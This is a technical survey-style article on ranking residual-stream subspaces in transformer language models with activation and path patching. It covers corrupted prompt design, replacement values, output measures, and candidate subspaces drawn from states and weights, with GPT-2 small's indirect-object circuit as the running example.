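# Ranking residual-stream subspaces in language models by activation and path patching

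## Residual streams, subspaces and patched runs

Activation patching tests which parts of a language model's internal state a behaviour depends on. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, stores the numbers it computes along the way, copies some of them into a run on a second prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The copied part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single direction in the space of internal vectors. By repeating the experiment for many directions, or sets of directions, researchers can rank them by effect size. The ranking should show which of them the model relies on for the behaviour.

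### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from those with high weight. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Much of the early patching work used GPT-2 small, a model released by OpenAI in 2019 that has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

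Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite the vector they receive. They compute an output and add it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the result as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's vector, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. This sum is the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and its value at one layer and one position is called a state. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to multiplying the vector by a constant when the input is fixed.

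Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the state by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless another layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces of the stream without interfering.

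Those parts need not line up with the vector's coordinates. Suppose we use a rotation matrix $R$ to turn every residual-stream state $h$ into $Rh$, and compensate by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $RW$ and each matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WR^\top$. Every layer then receives $WR^\top Rh = Wh$, as before, so the model's output is the same for every prompt even though the coordinates have changed. The model's behaviour therefore cannot reveal a meaning for, say, the fifth coordinate, and researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis. The neurons inside an MLP are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result.

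Trained models do not fit this argument perfectly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The architecture still lets layers read from and write to any direction, so a coordinate remains a poor default unit of analysis.

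The natural units are directions and, more generally, subspaces. A subspace is spanned by the columns of a matrix $P$, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and its dimension is the number of columns. Any state splits into a component inside the subspace and a component perpendicular to it. A subspace patch replaces the first and leaves the second unchanged. Many researchers expect concepts to correspond to directions or small subspaces, which Barez and colleagues call a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A patching experiment does not rely on this assumption, because it yields an effect size for any subspace, whether or not the subspace matches a nameable concept.

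### The indirect-object task

Much of the work on patching uses prompts that mention two names and then repeat one of them. A standard example reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes these prompts. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher score 99.3% of the time. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". Raising or lowering both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

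Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them. At the second "John", Duplicate Token heads and Induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use that signal to steer a later group, the Name Mover heads, away from "John". The Name Mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because Backup Name Mover heads took over the copying. This compensation complicates any ranking. Another group, the Negative Name Movers, makes the right answer less likely. With every attention head outside the circuit held at its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit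 difference.

Wang and colleagues found two signals in the output of the S-Inhibition heads. One carries the identity of the repeated name, and the other, which has the larger effect, carries the position where it first occurred. They separated the two with specially built prompts. Both signals pass through the same heads into the same residual stream, so replacing a head's entire output changes both. A patch can separate them only if it acts on something smaller than the head, such as a subspace, or if the prompts differ in just one signal.

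### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

A patching experiment has three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023) used this swap of the repeated name in their experiments on the task in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The patched run uses one of the two prompts again, but the researcher replaces part of the state at a chosen layer and position with the corresponding part from the other run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered state, so the measured effect includes everything that happens downstream, unless the researcher confines the change to chosen routes, as in path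 patching.

The copying can go in either direction. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the original values. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric, using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising the head's output, the neuron or the vector for either word breaks the completion. When components are denoised one at a time, only the neuron restores the completion, because restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" corrupted. The pattern reverses when either of two components would suffice, since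 denoising either one restores the behaviour but noising only one has no effect.

The sizes of these effects need a fixed sign convention. Let $M$ be the output measure, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs. Then

$$\text{raw effect} = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{patched}}, \qquad T = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $T$ is the total effect, the change that comes from replacing the whole prompt. Suppose the model scores 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, so that $T$ is 7. If noising a subspace brings the score down to 2.1, its raw effect is 1.4. A positive value is a move towards the corrupted run. If the score instead rises to 4.0, the raw effect is −0.5, which can happen when the clean values in the subspace were working against the right answer, as the Negative Name Movers do. One case has a known result and makes a good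 check on the code. Replacing the entire state at the last layer and the last position must give a raw effect of exactly $T$, because the logits depend on nothing else.

Not all published results use this convention. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as clean output minus patched output, as in the formula above. Zhang and Nanda use denoising and define the effect as patched output minus corrupted output. A denoising patch that fully restores the clean output has an effect of $T$ under their definition and zero under the other, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which run received the patch and which run supplied the baseline.

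### Where the method came from

The idea of patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which acts on the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the direct effect from the indirect effect that passes through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. In one example, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". The ratio was about 0.14, and it rose to 13.1 when they changed "nurse" to "man". To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". In present terms, this is a noising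 patch, although they reported proportional changes in a probability ratio, while later work reports logit differences.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test a stated hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two at a particular location. To test this, the network is run on 1, 2 and 3, but the contents of that location are replaced with what it held when the network ran on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is a stricter test than looking for a large raw effect, which shows only that the output changed, not whether it changed to the right value.

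Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They corrupted factual prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then restored the model's original states one at a time. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run. Restoring the most influential single state at the subject's last token in the corrupted run brought that average back to 19.5%. Later that year, Wang and colleagues added path patching in their work on the indirect-object task.

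The models in these older studies are tiny by present standards, but the experiment still has the same form. Barez and colleagues still define activation patching as replacing chosen activations and measuring the change in output. The replacement values usually come from a corrupted prompt, though some researchers use zeros or averages. Random noise is now less popular, and Heimersheim and Nanda noted that it sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt. The main drawback today is the amount of computation, since each component needs its own patched run. Newer methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

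### What a model uses and what an observer can decode

An older way to study a subspace is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Geiger and colleagues made the point formally with a small network built so that the information a probe finds plays no causal role.

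The gap also appears in networks that nobody designed to show it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the subspace the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection cut it by about one point. However, further experiments on the inputs to the attention mechanism suggested that the same depth directions help to compute where attention goes, so a subspace that looks unused under one intervention at one site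 can still matter under another.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two kinds of ranking in Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model from Google. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements and broke the model's states down into 16,384 learned directions called features. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer in 13 to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed it in about 6% of cases, and removing random sets changed it in 1%. Some of this difference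 was expected, because the more effective features were chosen partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. The probe was still somewhat useful for finding features that affect the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues considered how active each feature was as well as its alignment with the probe, the share of changed answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

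## Choosing the prompt pairs and the output measure

A subspace patch carries over only what differs between the two runs. Noising a subspace with matrix $P$ changes the state at the chosen site to

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{clean}} + PP^\top\Delta, \qquad \Delta = h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference vector. If $\Delta$ has no component inside the subspace, the patch changes nothing and the raw effect is exactly zero, even if the model could not do the task without that subspace. A ranking therefore belongs to a particular contrast between prompts.

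Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of corrupted prompt affects the result. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that represent the language, and may miss those that recall facts. The two rankings could differ completely and both be right. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

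### Two corruptions of one sentence

An example of a clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One corruption replaces the second "John" with "Mary". Another uses three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

After the swap, the prompt still contains a repeated name and still has a right answer. Because both prompts repeat a name, a subspace can score for carrying which name is repeated, but not for carrying only the fact that one is. The swap also changes both the right answer, from Mary to John, and its position, from the first name in the sentence to the second. Exchanging the names throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") changes only the answer, and reversing only the first two names changes only its position. In the reversed case, the total effect $T$ is close to zero, yet a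 subspace that carries the position of the repeated name should still have a large raw effect, because its corrupted value steers the Name Mover heads away from "Mary".

With three unrelated names, no name repeats, so there is no correct answer. Subspaces that signal repetition can then get a nonzero score, which is why Wang and colleagues used this corruption for path patching. But identity, position and repetition all change at once, so a high score does not show which of them the subspace carries. The total effect is also smaller than with the swap. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt, so their logit difference should be near 0, whereas the swap takes it to about −3.5. Neither corruption changes the grammar of the sentence, so a subspace that signals that a name comes next will score near zero under both.

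The choice of token to corrupt matters just as much. Zhang and Nanda first swapped the second "John" and patched one attention head at a time, and they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead replaced the two earlier names with random ones and kept the second "John" unchanged, they detected all three Name Movers and no S-Inhibition heads.

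Scores for factual recall also depend on the choice of prompt pairs. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced component outputs in GPT-2 small with outputs from other factual prompts. They scored each component by the mean squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts. When the two prompts shared a subject but asked for different facts about it, the first MLP scored 0.172 and the layer 9 attention heads scored 0.014. When both the subject and the requested fact differed, the scores were 0.214 and 0.067. A researcher who used only same-subject pairs would conclude that the layer 9 heads hardly matter.

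Two different rankings can come from the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of open models built for research. They varied only how common the prompt's tokens were in the training data, and an automated patching method returned different circuits for rare and common tokens. But the connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

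### Where the replacement values come from

Replacing activations with zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from randomly chosen prompts requires no carefully matched prompt pair, which makes it attractive for tasks where such pairs are hard to write.

Zero is the weakest choice of replacement value for a subspace. The component of a state inside a subspace is an average over prompts plus a deviation specific to the current prompt, and setting it to zero removes both. A subspace can then rank high because later layers rely on the average, which is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues gave this as a likely reason for their noisy results with zeroing. They used averages instead, but an average depends on which prompts it is taken over. An average over ordinary indirect-object sentences still carries the information that a name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences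 with three unrelated names.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion measures how much the model needed the original value. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

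$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f_a(x), f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $f_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ is a loss that grows as the two outputs diverge. For a subspace, $a$ has one number per dimension. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of its best member.

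On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the loss from the optimal constant was only 11% of the loss from zeroing for the median attention head or MLP. It was 33% of the loss from averages and 18% of the loss from random prompts. By this account, most of what zeroing measured was the harm done by the zeros themselves. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts:

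| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation has two drawbacks for ranking subspaces. Each subspace needs its own optimisation, and the loss counts any departure from normal output, so it doesn't distinguish a subspace that supports the right answer from one that works against it.

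Zeroing can also make a component look less important than it is. Guo and colleagues found that zeroing ranked the first MLP of GPT-2 small ninth of 24 components on factual recall, while their own measure, which compares a matched swap with zeroing, ranked it first. Swapping in the wrong content from another prompt disturbed the output 2.3 times as much as zeroing did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single-head ablation finds the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score ranged from 0.603 when heads were replaced with zeros to 0.753 when they were replaced with averages.

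*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The study looked for redundant attention heads in models that process images and text, and got very similar results with noise, zeros and values from other samples. However, it judged similarity by the final score on a hallucination benchmark, and a coarse division into redundant and useful heads can stay the same even when the order within each group changes considerably.

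### Noise against token replacement

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding Gaussian noise as in causal tracing and replacing the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length and denoised the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time, at the last subject token. Gaussian noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With token replacement the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

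On the indirect-object task, they used 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference, token replacement detected seven heads, and noise detected the same seven and one more. The methods disagreed more on a task where the model must give a year later than a given one. Each detected five helpful heads, three of them shared, and noise also marked as harmful three heads that token replacement did not. Noise does not always exaggerate effects, since token replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

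Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean indirect-object prompts, the Name Mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names, while noise left the heads' attention split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and recommended token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist.

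Later work has largely followed that advice. The MIB benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), supplies a fixed matched prompt for every test input. But *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. They corrupted the phrase with either noise or common English words, then restored the clean state at the last position. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, the restored state recovered 1% of the effect under noise and 47% under English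 words, because heads in the next few layers still had to read the other trigger positions, which noise had made unreadable. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that their structural claims hold under both methods, but a ranking of early sites would change considerably. The English words also widened the gap between the clean and corrupted runs more than noise did, with a median corrupted score of −2.4 against −0.9, although Kulumba and colleagues had worried that noise inflates percentages by widening that gap.

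*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) directly tested whether interventions on Google's Gemma 3 produced abnormal states. The altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths stayed within the natural range. This is weak evidence that the states were normal, because unaltered states from different trials were already almost parallel, with similarities of 0.997 or more in 95% of cases. A large component common to all states dominates cosine similarity, so an abnormal value in a small subspace could go undetected.

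### What each output measure hides

Changing the output measure can reverse a ranking even when the patches stay the same. Suppose that in the clean run "Mary" has a logit of 3.5, "John" has a logit of 0, and all other tokens together are as probable as "Mary". The probability of "Mary" is then 49%, which matches GPT-2 small's average for the right name on this task. Patching subspace A lowers both names' logits by 2, which reduces the probability of "Mary" to about 12% but leaves the logit difference between the names unchanged. Patching subspace B raises only the "John" logit by 2, which reduces the probability of "Mary" to just 45% but lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5. Subspace A therefore ranks first by change in probability, and subspace B ranks first by change in logit difference.

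| Change from the clean run | Subspace A | Subspace B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fall in probability of "Mary" | 37 points | 4 points |
| Fall in log probability of "Mary" | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| KL divergence | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Fall in accuracy ("Mary" above "John") | 0 | 0 |

Logit difference ranks B first and gives A a score of zero. This is appropriate for studying how the model chooses between the two names, since A only affects whether it names anyone. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most, partly because it is nearly linear in the residual stream. But a patch can also score well by damaging the model. If the damage leaves both names with the same logit, the difference is 0, which counts as half of the total effect on a swapped pair with scores of 3.5 and −3.5. Inspecting the two logits separately reveals this problem.

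The effect of a logit change on probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components that lower the correct answer's probability in denoising experiments. After the name swap, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two Negative Name Movers. With three unrelated names, the average was 0.0005, and they missed both. They found both heads in each case when they used logit difference.

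Log probability can fall without limit but saturates as the probability approaches 1. When an answer goes from 99% to 99.9%, its logit advantage over all the alternatives combined grows by 2.3, while its log probability rises by less than 0.01. Accuracy is worse for ranking because it registers only changes that cross a threshold. Ten subspaces may contribute equally, but the whole change in accuracy is attributed to the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold.

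KL divergence compares the full output distributions of two runs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{patched}}) = \sum_t p_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(t)}{p_{\text{patched}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, so it captures every change in the output, including changes irrelevant to the task. In a noising experiment it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish helpful subspaces from harmful ones.

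KL divergence has the advantage of not needing a right answer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied hyper-connections, a design that replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams and mixes them at each layer. They trained a 781-million-parameter model and tested it on 21,919 factual prompts, but only 65 passed their check that the model knew the fact. They therefore measured KL divergence, and found that two of the four streams were more sensitive to a changed word than the others. This result concerns next-word prediction in general and cannot show where the model holds factual knowledge, because the model mostly lacks that knowledge.

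Computing another measure takes little compute once the patched run exists, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording several. Disagreement between measures can show what a subspace does. For example, if patching a subspace produces a large KL divergence but no change in logit difference, as with A above, the subspace affects something other than the choice of name.

### Alignment, position and filtering

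Patching copies a state to the same position in another prompt, so the token at that position should play the same role in both prompts. Most authors enforce this by matching token counts. Zhang and Nanda kept the numbers in their addition problems at 250 or below because the tokenizer splits larger ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, handles unequal lengths by copying states only up to the length of the shorter text. The code then runs, but after an inserted word each state is copied one position away from its counterpart, so the patch changes both content and position.

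The contrast also limits which positions can matter. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so every state before the first changed token is identical in both runs. If the prompts differ only at the second "John", no subspace at "Mary" can have any effect. Later positions can also differ greatly in their effects. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied prompts that teach a task through examples. Transplanting the states at all the example answers succeeded in 94% of cases. Transplanting those at the example inputs never succeeded, so ranking subspaces at an input position would have compared only failed interventions.

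Many authors then discard prompts that the model gets wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, kept a pair only if the clean score was above 0 and exceeded the corrupted score by more than 0.5. *Failure by Interference* (2025) also required the model to prefer the new answer on the corrupted prompt. This helps because a behaviour has to occur before anyone can locate it, and a tiny gap between the clean and corrupted scores makes percentages unstable.

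But the filter selects prompts by the same quantity that the ranking is meant to explain. A prompt is more likely to pass if the subspaces that push towards the wrong answer are weak on it, so those subspaces look less important than they are across all prompts. *Failure by Interference* attributes errors in closing brackets to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, and these faulty mechanisms are hard to find using only prompts the model answers correctly. The bias must be slight for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, because the model almost always prefers the right name. It could be severe when only 65 of 21,919 prompts pass. Logit difference can also be computed for prompts the model answers wrongly, so a researcher can rank the subspaces with and without the filter and report how many prompts it removed.

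### When to noise and when to denoise

Noising is suited to finding what a behaviour needs, and denoising to finding what is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a denoised state in a late layer carries the results of all the clean computation before it. Denoising therefore favours late sites, though this does not distort comparisons between subspaces at the same site. For exploration, they recommend prompts that differ narrowly, which reduces both denoising's tendency to detect too little and noising's tendency to detect too much. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend varying everything it covers.

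The choice between noising and denoising matters less than it seems for a symmetric pair. Copying a subspace from the "Mary gave" prompt into the "John gave" prompt is the same computation in both cases. It is called noising if "John gave" is the clean prompt and denoising if "Mary gave" is. The measured effects are also the same size if the logit difference is always the clean prompt's answer minus the other answer, and each effect is measured relative to the unpatched run of the prompt that receives the patch. A researcher who patches every pair in both directions and averages the effects therefore gets the same ranking for noising and denoising.

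This equivalence does not hold with three unrelated names. Suppose a subspace carries only the position of the repeated name. Noising it removes the signal that steers attention away from "John", so the logit difference falls. Denoising it in the sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol steers attention towards Alice, which does not affect the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so the subspace scores about zero. This is probably why Zhang and Nanda, who denoised, found no S-Inhibition heads after replacing the first two names with random ones.

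## Choosing the subspaces to be ranked

To use the patch formula $h_{\text{clean}} + PP^\top\Delta$, a researcher still has to choose the matrix $P$. A residual stream contains infinitely many subspaces, so researchers can rank only the ones they propose. They can derive candidates from the model's states or weights, or search for subspaces that change the output when patched. Each approach relies on an assumption about where the important subspaces lie.

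### Candidates from the states

Random subspaces require the fewest assumptions. A researcher draws a random rotation matrix and groups its columns into blocks that each span a subspace. On average, a random subspace with $k$ of the stream's $d$ dimensions contains $k/d$ of the squared length of any difference vector, so 64 random dimensions of GPT-2 small contain about a twelfth of it. A candidate that ranks no higher than random subspaces of the same dimension has captured no more than chance would. Blocks of the original coordinates are a less neutral baseline. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, found that many such blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B were already nearly independent of one another.

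Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most over a set of prompts, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Huang and Hahn found that variance was a poor guide to patching effect at one site in GPT-2 small. This contradicts the assumption behind taking the leading components as the main candidates, which is that the model relies on whatever varies most. They patched blocks of components at the second "John", using prompt pairs that reverse the first two names. The 32 leading components accounted for 78% of the variance there but had a raw effect of only 0.22 when patched. The 192 components with the least variance accounted for about 2% of it and had a raw effect of 1.48. Per dimension, the two effects were almost equal.

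With labelled prompts, a researcher can look for a direction that represents a particular variable. The simplest way is to average the states for each of two classes and subtract one average from the other. If the variable is the position of the repeated name, the classes are sentences where that name comes first and sentences where it comes second. The weight vector of a linear probe also gives a direction, which can differ from the difference of means because the fit also depends on how the states vary within each class. Both methods require the researcher to choose the variable in advance, and a single direction suits a variable with two values better than one with many.

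A probe must also have learned its variable before its direction is worth patching, and high accuracy can be misleading evidence that it has. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models texts describing objects being put into numbered boxes, removed or moved. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B to detect, partway through the text, which objects were in the box just mentioned. The probes were 88% accurate on objects that the text had mentioned, but they detected only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of their positive answers were right. Most objects are absent from any given box, so a probe can be accurate by usually answering "absent".

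A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate subspaces without labeled data. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Single features are awkward to patch alone. Suppose one feature means "the previous token is John" and another means "the previous token is Mary". In a run with "John", patching only the John feature from a run with "Mary" removes John without adding Mary, while patching only the Mary feature leaves both names active. Patching a subspace that contains both features replaces John with Mary.

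Huang and Hahn built such subspaces by adapting an existing method for clustering features that point in similar directions. For each cluster in turn, they reconstructed the states from that cluster's features alone, removed the directions already assigned to earlier clusters, and kept the strongest remaining directions. The subspaces therefore depend on the order of the clusters. They also depend on the autoencoder, which is trained on the states without accounting for how the model's weights use them.

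### Candidates from the weights

Attention weights show directly which directions a head can read and write. Each head has a QK matrix, which determines where it attends, and an OV matrix, which determines what it copies. In GPT-2 small, both are 768 by 768 but have rank 64. Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The candidates for ranking are the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. In an OV matrix, each term reads the component of the state along $v_i$, scales it by $s_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. In a QK matrix, each term multiplies one token's component along $u_i$ by another token's component along $v_i$, and the sum of these products determines the attention.

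Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used this decomposition to find how heads in the indirect-object circuit communicate. They measured how strongly one head's output feeds into another by multiplying the relevant matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs when whole matrices were used, but the signal was much clearer with single terms. For example, one of an S-Inhibition head's 64 terms scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to a Name Mover head. Removing the highest-scoring term from an S-Inhibition head generally reduced the Name Mover head's preference for attending to the right name by 7 to 14%, though one of the four heads showed little effect. They also found a two-dimensional channel from a Duplicate Token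 head to the S-Inhibition heads, but no comparable channel for the keys of Induction heads, so the assumption that heads communicate through a few dimensions does not always hold.

Weight-derived candidates also presuppose that singular vectors line up with the features the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, worked out when they should. Suppose a head learns to attend whenever feature $x$ is present in one token and feature $y$ in another. They proved that, in their model of training, its QK matrix reduces to a single term with

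$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features of each token spread over the space. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $u$ points exactly along $x$ and $v$ along $y$. Otherwise the singular vectors can tilt away from the features. A head that responds to several pairs of features raises another difficulty, because singular vectors are perpendicular and features need not be. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, training made the features that mattered to the head nearly perpendicular, and all 20 pairs aligned. The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect: as the theory predicts, a few singular directions account for much of the attention score.

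Other work narrows the candidate subspaces using a single prompt. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) isolates the signals that make a head attend where it does. For a given head and pair of tokens, the method searches for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace without which the head would not have attended from one token to the other. The refined method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also works on one head and one pair of tokens at a time. The resulting subspace can differ between prompts, so a researcher who averages effects over many prompts must first choose one subspace for all of them.

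### Neighbor distance minimization

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), the main method in Huang and Hahn's paper, divides the whole residual stream into subspaces without labels or a hypothesis. It relies on many features being mutually exclusive. The previous token can be "Mary" or "John" but not both, whereas knowing which token it is gives little information about other features, such as its position in the text. Huang and Hahn argue that a model can pack mutually exclusive features into one subspace because they never interfere, but benefits from keeping features that often occur together perpendicular to each other.

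They illustrate the method with a three-dimensional example in which three mutually exclusive features lie in the horizontal plane, two more lie along the vertical axis, and every state is the sum of one feature from each group. The states fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has a close neighbour. Projecting them onto a vertical plane that mixes the groups spreads them over an area, where they lie further apart. The correct division is the one with the smallest distances between neighbours.

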